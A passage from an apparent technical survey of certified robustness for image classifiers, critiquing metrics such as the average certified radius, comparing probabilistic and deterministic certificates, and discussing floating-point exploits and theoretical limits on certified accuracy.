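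- The "alternative Lebesgue measure" (ALM) is the geometric mean of all the sᵢ times R. It is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid.

ALM is never smaller than the ℓ2 radius and can be much larger. Suppose 30 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image have s = 0.1 and the rest have s = 2. The ℓ2 radius is then 0.1R and the ALM is about 1.94R, more than 19 times as large. An attacker who can choose any direction would concentrate on the 30 weakly protected values, where the proof covers only 0.1R, so a leaderboard for ℓ2 perturbations has to use the ℓ2 radius. Hong and colleagues call ALM an auxiliary measure "instead of a formal guarantee", yet their certification algorithm can return either number. A certified accuracy computed from ALM cannot be compared with one computed from the ℓ2 radius, even at the same nominal radius.

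The most adaptable version of the method, which generates a separate noise pattern for each image, has a second difficulty. The pattern includes both the strengths sᵢ and an average shift μ. The proof computes the pattern from the clean image x and applies it to every perturbed image x + δ, but a deployed classifier receives only x + δ and would compute the pattern from that.

In an extreme case, suppose the generator recognizes a frog and chooses a shift that makes the base classifier label any picture a frog. With that shift held fixed, no small perturbation changes the vote, so the certified radius is huge. But if a tiny perturbation makes the generator classify the picture as a bird, it chooses the bird shift instead and the answer changes.

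Hong and colleagues argue that fixing the pattern is sound because certification always refers to a particular clean input. Their theorem is correct for a classifier with a fixed pattern, but it does not cover the classifier that would run in practice. Dual smoothing does cover that classifier, because it also certifies the choice of noise. Hong and colleagues' two simpler versions avoid this problem by using one pattern for the whole dataset, and they give valid ℓ2 certificates if the radius is R times the smallest sᵢ.

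### The average certified radius

Since 2020, many papers on smoothing have summarized a model by its average certified radius. This is the average over the test set, counting each correctly classified image at its certified radius and every other image as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues argue that the average radius is a poor measure of robustness. Of the 13 papers they examined from leading conferences, ten trained their own models and claimed state-of-the-art results. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average radius alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

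Their theoretical objection begins with a classifier that always gives the same answer. All votes agree, so each image of the favored class receives the largest radius that the number of votes allows. That radius grows without limit as the number of votes rises, and so does the average. On a dataset with two equally common classes, Sun and colleagues compare this trivial classifier with one that gives the correct label to 90% of the noisy copies of every image, both with σ = 1:

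| Votes per image | Always the same answer | 90% correct votes on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

As the number of votes increases, the order changes twice, and beyond 200 votes the trivial classifier stays ahead. With the usual 100,000 votes, the trivial classifier averages about 1.9 and the useful one about 1.26. The ranking thus depends on the computing budget, and at realistic budgets a classifier that is wrong on half of the images ranks higher.

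Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1, so raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an image's radius, as much as raising p_A from zero to 0.76. An image with p_A below one half contributes nothing to the average radius, so a small improvement there has no effect. A developer who wants a higher average therefore has reason to neglect the hard images and work on those the network already classifies almost perfectly.

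Sun and colleagues then looked for this pattern in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, every method with a better average radius than plain training on noisy images also had more images with p_A close to zero. They also measured how strongly each image affected the network's weights during training. Easy images (p_A above one half) had about half as much effect as hard ones under plain noise training, but more than four times as much under CAT-RS, the best earlier method by average radius.

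As a further test, they tried to raise the average by neglecting hard images on purpose. After some initial training, they discarded every training image whose p_A was below a threshold. They then showed the network the remaining images more often the larger their radius, and searched for noise that would still fool the classifier on easy images. This gave the highest average radius yet on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it reproduced 85% to 97% of the gains that years of research had brought. The CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 show where the gains come from:

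| Training method | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the average radius rises and accuracy at radius 0 falls by more than nine points, but certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rises by 15 points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made real progress at large radii.

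At this noise level, some of that progress came without a visible loss of accuracy on hard images. Discarding only the hard training images left accuracy at radius 0 practically the same as in the first row, at 68.4%, and raised certified accuracy to 49.5% at radius 0.5 and 29.0% at radius 1.0. At σ = 1.0, however, the same change lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 51.5% to 46.8%.

Certified accuracy at a fixed radius is harder to inflate, because each image counts once no matter how large its certified radius is. It still doesn't show the accuracy lost on hard images. A table for radius 1.0 would rank the model in the last row first, although that model makes the most errors on unperturbed images.

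A trivial classifier that always answers "frog" is also a useful baseline on CIFAR-10, with a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius. The network trained on noisy images at σ = 1.0 reaches only 6.0% at radius 2.0, where the leaderboard's best entry reaches 20.3%.

Sun and colleagues recommend two replacements for the average radius. If papers use the same number of votes and error rate, they should report the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, although, again, no single model has all those scores. Otherwise, they should publish the distribution of p_A over the test images. For a given σ, one model is better than another, whatever the number of votes, if it has a larger share of images with p_A above each threshold from 0.5 to 1. If the two models' curves cross, readers can see which images each model does worse on.

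## What probabilistic and deterministic certificates each guarantee

The SoK leaderboard ranks deterministic and probabilistic certificates in the same tables, with a column that shows the type. Probabilistic certificates have a small chance of error, but the more important difference is that the two types apply to different classifiers. A deterministic certificate covers the network that labels the image, while a smoothing certificate covers an ideal vote that no computer can carry out in full.

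### What each certificate asserts

A deterministic certificate guarantees that the network itself gives the same label everywhere within the radius. It follows from the network's weights by calculation, so it can be false only if the software has a bug or rounding affects the result.

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, the ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, their procedure either abstains or returns a class and a radius R such that g returns that class everywhere within R. The probability comes from the random noise in the certification run, not from the attack. With α = 0.001, the chance that a run on a given image produces a false certificate is at most one in a thousand. If the certificate is true, no perturbation within R changes g's label.

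The proof also requires that the votes be independent. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a base classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards. A certification run with 100,000 votes would find complete agreement and certify a large radius, but the label would later change without any perturbation.

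### From one image to a whole test set

With α = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 10. The effect on certified accuracy is usually smaller, because a false certificate raises the score at radius 0.25 only if the image's true radius is below 0.25 and the estimated radius is above it. With 100,000 votes, the estimate is rarely far from the true radius.

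Cohen and colleagues also derive a correction for the worst case. Let s be the measured certified accuracy on m images, and let ρ be the accepted chance that the corrected figure is still too high. The true certified accuracy is then at least

(s − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)) / (1 − α).

With α = ρ = 0.001, their score of 61% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 falls to 60.8%. Their 37% on ImageNet at radius 1.0 falls to about 36%, a larger correction because they tested only 500 images. The standard error from the choice of those images is about twice as large as the ImageNet correction.

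Some users may need all 10,000 certificates to be true at once. The chance that at least one is false is no more than 10,000 times α (a union bound), so α = 10⁻⁷ keeps it to at most 0.1%. This stricter setting lowers the largest possible radius from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ. For an image with 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the radius falls only from about 2.29σ to 2.27σ. Papers on smoothing could therefore give this guarantee for a whole test set with almost no drop in their scores.

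Neither setting allows selective reruns. If someone certifies an image 100 times at α = 0.001 and keeps the largest radius, the chance that the resulting certificate is false can be almost 10%.

### The vote that users actually get

A working system has to stop after a finite number of votes. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues counts the votes for the two leading classes and abstains if the lead could easily be due to chance. It returns a class other than g's with probability at most α. They measured its answers on ImageNet with σ = 0.25:

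| Votes per image | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Most abstentions with 100 votes were on images that g misclassifies anyway, so the small vote loses little accuracy on ordinary images.

An attacker can make abstentions much more common. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a perturbation slightly smaller than R may leave the correct class with barely more than half of the votes. In the earlier example, with p_A = 0.99, σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.58, a perturbation of 0.57 reduces the correct class's share to about 52% in the worst case. With 1,000 votes and α = 0.001, the leader needs at least 553 votes to pass the test, so the system abstains about 98% of the time, even though g's label has not changed and the certificate is still true.

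A certificate with a smaller radius can guarantee that the system answers, as well as that its label is stable. For the system to answer at least 99% of the time with 1,000 votes, the correct class needs a share of about 59%, which reduces the guaranteed radius by 0.22σ. With 100 votes, the reduction is 0.72σ. In the example, the radius would fall from 0.58 to about 0.53 with 1,000 votes, or to about 0.40 with 100. Certified accuracy doesn't reflect the abstentions that an attacker causes after certification.

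Deterministic certificates have no such gap. The certified network is the one in use, and it always returns a class.

### What an answer and a certificate cost

A 1-Lipschitz network produces a label and a certified radius in one forward pass. Branch-and-bound may search for minutes, and its result holds for only one chosen radius. Brau and colleagues note that a complete verifier could find the radius by binary search, but each step would need another verification run.

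Smoothing needs a predictable amount of computation, but far more than a Lipschitz network does. On a consumer graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. At that speed, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take 64 days, while LiResNet certified them in under a minute. Computing a smoothed label without a certificate takes much less time, 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 votes.

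Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, try to remove most of this cost so that small devices can certify their own answers. Their method, LBS, replaces the noisy copies with an approximation:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and compute how its internal features respond to very small changes in the pixels.
2. Treat that response as linear, which turns Gaussian noise on the pixels into approximately Gaussian noise on the class scores.
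3. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family that is easy to sample.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from it, count how often the predicted class comes first, and put a lower confidence bound on that share into the usual radius formula.

The samples in the last step are short lists of class probabilities, so they take almost no computation compared with passes through a network. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with a small network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691, a 494-fold speedup. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, the time for a 110-layer network fell from 92 seconds to 2.8.

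LBS is fast, but the claim that it preserves smoothing's formal guarantee does not hold up. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results from Lin and colleagues on a server GPU with σ = 0.5. "Early stopping" is a 2024 method by Voráček that uses confidence bounds designed to remain valid no matter when sampling stops.

| Method | Trained with noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
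| Ordinary smoothing | no | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Ordinary smoothing | yes | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 |
| Early stopping | yes | 63.6% | 40.9% | 22.0% | 1.2 |
| LBS | no | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% | 0.7 |

The first and last rows use the same type of network, trained without noise. With real votes, the correct class has a provable majority on 8.4% of the images, while LBS gives a lower bound above one half on 85.4%. Its supposed lower bound therefore appears to be far above the true share of votes for most images. A certificate at radius 1.0 requires at least 97.7% of the votes, and the real votes never reached that level in this test.

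The error probably comes from the linear approximation. It is accurate for very small changes, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on 3,072 colour values has a typical length of about 28. The paper's theorem limits only the error from switching to a Dirichlet distribution, and only when the class scores vary little. The confidence bound in step 4 accounts for random variation in the Dirichlet samples, but not for either of these errors. LBS scores are therefore estimates, like those of GenEllips, and don't belong in a ranking of certificates.

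Early stopping is the more useful result in the table. It keeps the real votes and nearly the same certified accuracy while cutting the time by a factor of eight. On ImageNet, the time fell from 124 to 25 seconds.

### Rounding errors in verifiers

All the proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in single precision), and round the result of nearly every operation. So a margin that is positive in the verifier's calculation can be slightly negative when the network runs.

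Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to contradict MIPVerify, a complete verifier that treats the search for an adversarial example as an optimization problem. They darkened a certified image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the point in the ball with the smallest margin, and randomly changed its pixels by about 0.0000002 until the running network returned a different label.

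The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same network. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded for 25 of the 32 images with Winograd, a fast convolution algorithm, but for only 6 with another method on the same graphics processor. These rates do not apply to ordinary test images, because the attack set the brightness of each starting image to put it at the edge of what MIPVerify could certify.

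CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds happened to provide a safety margin. But Jia and Rinard could still fool CROWN by designing the network themselves. They set one neuron exactly at the threshold where the verifier calculated that it would stay inactive, but rounding in the running network activated it. This is a risk for anyone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

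Certifying a slightly larger radius than necessary does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, because a designer can scale up their effect. Jia and Rinard discuss sounder options. A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as some incomplete verifiers already do. Developers can also restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding the output removes any remaining error. Rounding the bounds this way works only if the verifier also accounts for how the deployed network does its arithmetic, so switching to Winograd convolution or lower precision can invalidate the proof.

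### Rounding errors in certified radii

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited rounding errors in the certified radius. For a linear classifier with two classes, the exact distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂. Rounding can make the computed value slightly too large, so that the certified ball contains adversarial examples just inside its surface. Their attack moves straight towards the boundary by the certified distance, then tests many neighbouring floating-point values.

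Rounding also affects the computed length of the perturbation, so the attack was evaluated with two tests. The lenient test accepts the length as ordinary software computes it. Under that test, the attack succeeded on more than 50% of inputs for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier on MNIST, and up to 15% for a neural network with radii from a leading verifier. The strict test requires a guaranteed upper bound on the true length to lie within the certified radius. Success rates under the strict test were lower but still above zero.

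In many of the violations, the perturbation differed from the certified radius only around the thirteenth decimal place. But the size of the error depends on the data and the number of operations, and Jin and colleagues show that an attack can succeed even after subtracting 0.1 from the radius. They fix this with interval arithmetic, which keeps a rounded-down and a rounded-up value for every intermediate result. The lower end of the final interval is a safe radius.

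Rounding error has a negligible effect on the scores of ordinary Lipschitz networks. Voráček and Hein estimate it at about 10⁻⁸ per layer in single precision, and small Lipschitz constants keep later layers from magnifying it much. Even if every radius on CIFAR-10 were too large by a millionth, the expected change in the score at 36/255 would be about one hundredth of an image.

Programming errors can matter much more. Hu, Leino and colleagues found that the public code for SLL layers did not enforce the stated Lipschitz constant, and they worked out a correction with its developers. The error may explain why published tables disagree on SLL's score at radius 108/255.

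### Rounding errors in smoothing

In randomized smoothing, rounding can make the certified radius wrong by a large amount. Voráček and Hein show this with a classifier that takes a single number x, subtracts a = 210/255, adds a back, and returns class 1 if the result equals x exactly. The result always equals x in exact arithmetic, but floating-point subtraction can lose digits, so the result may differ from x.

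The test passes almost every time when x is random noise added to a, because the computer produced x by adding something to a, but it passes only 46% of the time when x is noise added to 0. With σ = 0.5, smoothing therefore certifies class 1 around a with a radius of 1.26, or 1.9 with the usual confidence bound. The point 0 is 0.82 away from a, within both radii, but its majority label is class 0.

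Smoothing works because the noisy copies of two nearby images come from overlapping distributions. But after rounding, the copies of one image can contain traces of its original pixel values that copies of the other almost never have. Suppose each of 1,536 colour values, half of those in a CIFAR-10 image, has a 99% chance of taking a value possible for both images. The chance that all of them do is about two in ten million. A classifier that detects these traces can therefore tell the two images apart despite the noise.

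Voráček and Hein extended the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the ten classes merged into two. Their classifier has 100% certified accuracy at radius 3, yet every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. The classifier needs only linear layers and ReLUs. A dishonest supplier who knew the test set could combine it with a normal network, which would handle all other images.

Their repair is a smoothing procedure that remains valid in floating-point arithmetic, given a source of fair random bits. It adds almost no computation for images, whose pixels take a limited set of values. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, the new certificates were very similar to the old ones. Leaderboard scores submitted in good faith are therefore probably close to correct, but an auditor who certifies someone else's model should use the repaired procedure.

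### Whether one table should rank both

Sampling error is too small to justify separate tables for probabilistic and deterministic certificates. The worst-case correction above lowered certified accuracy by about 0.2 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set, far less than the gaps between most methods. A joint table also shows how the two families compare at each radius. In Hu, Leino and colleagues' comparison with smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, their enlarged LiResNet trailed single-step diffusion denoising by 9.8 points at radius 0.25 but only 0.4 points at radius 1.0.

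A single table for both kinds of certificate is therefore reasonable for showing what share of images any method can certify at a given radius. It is a poor guide to choosing a system, because it leaves out the time per image and the abstentions that an attacker can cause. Adding columns for the number of votes, α, the number of test images and the certification time would fix much of this.

The main argument for smoothing is that it works with large pretrained models, which have helped it gain a wide lead on ImageNet. Smoothing also treats the base classifier as a black box, so an auditor can certify a model without seeing its weights.

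Deterministic proofs are easier to recheck. Anyone with the weights can confirm a network's Lipschitz constants once, then compute the radius for each image from the network's output scores. A second verifier can repeat a branch-and-bound proof. One can also recheck a smoothing certificate with fresh noise, and the probability that two independent runs at α = 0.001 are both wrong is at most one in a million, but the second run takes as much computation as the first. Lipschitz networks are currently the most practical choice for systems that must certify each answer in real time, despite their lower certified accuracy.

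## Why certified accuracy stays low and levels off

On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the highest certified accuracy is 41.78%, for SortNet trained with generated images. Empirical robust accuracy is much higher. The public leaderboard RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that classifies 93.68% of the test images correctly without an attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Later that year, Amini and colleagues used a method called MeanSparse to raise the record to 75.28%, more than 33 points above the certified record.

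An image can lack a certificate because the network misclassifies it, or because some perturbation within the radius makes the network misclassify it. The network may also be robust on the image, but no verifier can prove it in the time allowed. Sometimes no classifier could be robust, for example when two images with different labels are so close that the balls of that radius around them overlap. Better training can produce more robust networks and better verifiers can supply missing proofs, but neither can make it possible to certify both images when their balls overlap.

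### Robust but unprovable

De Palma's CC-Dist experiments separate lack of robustness from lack of proof, because the adversarially trained teacher and the certified student have the same seven-layer architecture. At 8/255, the teacher has 78.16% clean accuracy and 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, but branch-and-bound certified none of the first 500 test images. The student has 55.13% clean accuracy, 36.80% under attack and 35.8% certified on the same 500 images. Its certified accuracy on the full test set is 35.52%, so De Palma's figures account for all the test images:

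| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the unperturbed image | 21.8% | 44.9% |
| Correct, but an attack succeeds | 36.5% | 18.3% |
| Survives attack, no certificate | about 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Certified | about 0% | 35.5% |

AutoAttack may have missed adversarial examples for some of the teacher's 41.6%, but probably not for many. On the smallest CIFAR-10 network in the SoK benchmark, complete verifiers proved robustness for 19 of the 22 images that survived attack. The teacher is much larger, which makes proofs harder to find but doesn't make the network less robust.

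The student has almost no unproved images, so even a perfect verifier could raise its score only to 36.8%. It gets the remaining images wrong, with or without an attack. Certified training has therefore produced a network that verifiers can handle, unlike the one it replaces, but accuracy is 23 points lower on clean images and 5 points lower under attack.

The student's accuracy is closer to the teacher's at smaller radii. At 2/255, the teacher has 88.23% clean accuracy and 73.26% accuracy under attack, which are less than seven and less than three points above the student's, respectively. A better verifier could still raise the student's certified accuracy there, since about six points of its accuracy under attack have no certificate. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, even the teacher, which was trained without provable bounds, has certificates for 17.4% of the first 500 images.

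These 500-image samples can be unrepresentative. On downscaled ImageNet, the student's certified accuracy is 5.6% on the first 500 images but about 14% on the full test set.

### What interval analysis cannot prove

One possible reason IBP-trained networks are less accurate is that accurate networks with tight interval bounds do not exist. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that interval analysis has a limit even on a dataset of three points.

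Three points lie on a line at −2, 0 and 2, and the middle one has a different label from the other two. Since neighbours are 2 apart, a perfect classifier could be robust around each point at every radius below 1. If a ReLU network does this, with a positive output for the middle class and a negative one for the other, its output must be zero at −1 and 1, where the regions meet. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at two such inputs, interval bound propagation (IBP) on some smaller range strictly between them gives bounds that include that output. For this network the bounds include zero, so at some radius below 1 IBP cannot prove the middle label.

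The argument works only if the regions touch. At a fixed radius of 0.99, small gaps remain in which the output can change sign, so a positive result applies. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove that any continuous function has a ReLU network that approximates it as closely as desired, with interval bounds as close as desired to the function's true range. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends this to a broad class of other activation functions. Interval analysis therefore does not rule out high certified accuracy at 8/255, but a suitable network may be impractically large, or training may not find it.

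For networks with a single hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a limit that holds at a fixed radius too. Their proof uses points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels. At radius α, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust at all the points once there are 2/α + 5 of them, rounded up, which is nine points for α = 0.5. A network with one hidden layer can still be robust at all nine, even though interval analysis cannot prove it.

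Tighter bounds ease these limits but don't remove them. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies methods that enclose each ReLU separately, as CROWN does. The tighter methods can exactly analyse networks for more functions of one variable. But for some simple functions of several variables, even the tightest of these methods can't exactly analyse any ReLU network that computes the function.

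Branch-and-bound avoids all these limits because it splits cases until the bounds are exact. Loose interval bounds now matter mainly in training, which has to keep them narrow. Mao and colleagues found that certified networks have fewer active neurons than others, which suggests that training narrows the bounds partly by leaving capacity unused.

### Why tighter bounds train worse networks

Training on tighter bounds usually lowers accuracy, which is surprising if loose bounds also lower it. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bounds at radius 0.3. They measured tightness by applying each kind to one ordinary network and computing the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, where a larger area means tighter bounds.

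| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network. Any network that IBP can certify, hBox can certify too, so the best possible network for hBox is at least as good as the best one for IBP. The lower score must therefore come from the training process, which fails to find that network.

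Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the training loss. One is discontinuity, which affects hBox, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. CROWN's lower line for an unstable ReLU has slope 0 if the neuron's input range extends further below zero than above it, and slope 1 if it extends further above. Suppose the margin is ReLU(z), with z between −1 and u. When u rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the slope switches from 0 to 1 and the lower bound on the margin drops from 0 to −1. Training follows the gradient, which doesn't reflect this jump.

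The other property is sensitivity. DeepZ encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the ends of the neuron's range. The loss is continuous, but the slopes change whenever the weights do, and these changes combine across layers, so the gradient approximates the change in loss well only for very small steps. IBP has neither this problem nor the previous one.

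Balauca and colleagues try to repair the loss with Gaussian loss smoothing, which replaces the loss at the current weights with an average over random Gaussian changes to those weights. The averaging turns jumps in the loss into slopes. CTBench, whose three authors all worked on the smoothing paper too, still describes the interval bound as the most effective one for training.

The paradox explains why researchers have not replaced IBP with something tighter. The explanation is well supported for small networks, where researchers could compare many kinds of bounds in experiments. It also means that the obstacle lies in optimization, so a better training method could remove it.

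### Smoothing and the number of pixels

Randomized smoothing avoids loose bounds on layers but has a limit of its own under ℓ∞. Converting its ℓ2 radius for an image with d colour values means dividing by √d, which leaves an ℓ∞ radius of

ε = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d.

For Gaussian noise, no other proof based on the same votes can guarantee robustness beyond this ε. The worst base classifier consistent with those votes has a flat boundary, which may be perpendicular to the direction in which all colour values change equally. In that case, a perturbation slightly larger than ε can reach the boundary.

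Under this formula, certifying a CIFAR-10 image at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, and 8/255 requires 1.74. Published smoothing scores are competitive at the smaller radius. At 8/255, smoothing can certify at least 20.3% of images, the leaderboard's best score at the larger ℓ2 radius of 2.0, but probably less than the 35.84% that the best ReLU network certifies. On full-size ImageNet, 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Because 100,000 votes can certify a radius of at most 3.8 times the noise's standard deviation, that standard deviation would need to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range.

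In 2020, three groups studied whether another kind of noise could avoid the factor √d. Yang and colleagues showed that, in high dimensions, smoothing cannot achieve useful certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii much above the order of 1/√d. Blum and colleagues proved that to certify a radius ε, the variance of the noise on almost every pixel must grow in proportion to d·ε². Kumar and colleagues obtained the same 1/√d decline for noise drawn independently from the same distribution at each pixel.

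All three results assume that the certificate uses only the class probabilities under noise and must hold for every base classifier. A proof that also used the base classifier's weights could do better, though smoothing would then no longer treat the classifier as a black box.

The bounds give the amount of noise a certificate needs, but they don't measure how much that noise lowers accuracy. If an image's resolution doubles in each direction, d becomes four times as large and the required noise doubles, but averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise again. If the class is still recognizable at the lower resolution, the certified ℓ∞ radius need not shrink. The limit is therefore most severe when the class depends on fine detail, and it gets worse with image size only to the extent that classification requires the extra pixels.

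The dimension bounds have no √d factor under ℓ2, so they cannot explain why CIFAR-10 smoothing scores in the ℓ2 tables stayed flat from 2019 to 2023.

### A claimed ceiling for every method

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that the data limit certified accuracy whatever the method. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve when some inputs could belong to more than one class. A blurred photograph might show a cat or the back of a dog, for example, and even the best classifier can only pick the likelier answer. If P(k | x) is the probability that input x belongs to class k, the Bayes error is the average of

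1 − max_k P(k | x)

over all inputs.

Robustness requires each image's label to apply throughout the ball around it. Zhang and Sun model this by spreading the probability of each image evenly over its ball, which convolves the data distribution with the ball. Spreading cannot lower the Bayes error, and can raise it by making separate classes overlap. They then calculate how many images lie too close to a class boundary for any classifier to be robust on them.

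They first tested the theory on Moons, an artificial dataset of two crescent-shaped classes whose exact distribution they knew. With ε = 0.15, spreading raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%, and the calculated ceiling on certified accuracy was 85.72%. A network with certified training reached 84.24%.

For CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, the estimated ceiling on certified accuracy is 67.49%. The published record at that radius is 65.08%, so if the estimate is right, certified training can gain only about two more points. The estimated ceiling falls as the radius grows, more sharply for CIFAR-10 than for Moons, so the theory behind it would predict a lower plateau at 8/255.

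Nobody knows the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, so Zhang and Sun's estimate depends heavily on how they model it. They use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability around each known image and adds the bumps together. The width of the bumps affects how much the classes overlap. For example, if two images with different labels are at distance 1 on a line and each has a Gaussian bump, the Bayes error is 2.3% with a standard deviation of 0.25 and 15.9% with a standard deviation of 0.5.

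Real images may be too far apart for the classes to overlap. At a radius of 2/255, the balls around two images overlap only if the images differ by at most four brightness steps in each of their 3,072 colour values. Photographs of different objects are almost never that similar.

To the objection that real classes are well separated, Zhang and Sun answer that photography and compression lose information, and that human annotators disagreed on the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they re-examined. But ambiguous images limit clean accuracy too. Zhang and Sun's lowest estimate of the Bayes error on the two image datasets, 3.1%, would cap clean accuracy at 96.9%, while Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%.

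Bartoldson and colleagues' network is further evidence against the ceiling of 67.49% at 2/255. It classifies 73.71% of the test images correctly under attack at 8/255, and the 8/255 ball contains the 2/255 ball. For the ceiling to apply to this test set, more than 600 of those images would need adversarial examples at 2/255 that AutoAttack missed while searching the larger ball. That is possible, since surviving an attack doesn't prove that an image has no adversarial examples, but it is unlikely.

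Certified accuracy at 8/255 may have a real ceiling, but it appears to be much higher than 42%. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the team's network misclassified. They judged 727 invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed the labelled class. A classifier that agreed with people on altered images would therefore lose about 7% of the test set. This is not a mathematical limit, because a classifier could still return the original label for such an image. The study was small, and attacks on another network would produce other invalid images, but even a much larger share would leave the ceiling well above 42%.

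### Small networks, little data and limited effort

Comparing 41.78% certified accuracy with 73.71% accuracy under attack is unfair to certified training, because Bartoldson and colleagues used far more resources. Their network has 94 layers and trained on 500 million samples, with about seven synthetic images for every real one. Most certified ReLU networks have seven layers and train only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 real images.

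CTBench makes it possible to separate these differences. At 8/255, the same seven-layer network reaches 42.48% accuracy under attack when trained with EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training, and 35.41% certified accuracy when trained with MTL-IBP. That seven-point gap accounts for only part of the 38 points between MTL-IBP and the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. The other 31 points come from scale and better training.

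The seven-layer network isn't very robust under ordinary adversarial training either. When trained against a standard multi-step attack, it reaches 35.93% accuracy under attack in CTBench, hardly more than the IBP-trained network's 35.48%, though its clean accuracy is 30 points higher. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) even found that pure IBP can beat a strong multi-step form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large radii, using shallower networks and longer training. At large radii, then, IBP mainly lowers a small network's clean accuracy.

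There are reasons to doubt that enlarging a ReLU network trained with IBP would raise its certified accuracy as much as its accuracy under attack. The error in the interval bounds grows with depth, and a larger network has more neurons for branch-and-bound to split. CTBench cites earlier work that recommends making IBP-trained networks wider instead of deeper, so copying the 94-layer design would probably fail. More data has helped only modestly at this radius, adding about two points to SortNet's score.

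Limited effort doesn't convincingly explain why certified accuracy stays low at 8/255. Careful retuning raised plain IBP's certified accuracy by about three points at 2/255 but only 0.3 points at 8/255, where six years of new losses and teachers have added little more.

Scale has limits even for networks without certificates. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

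L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

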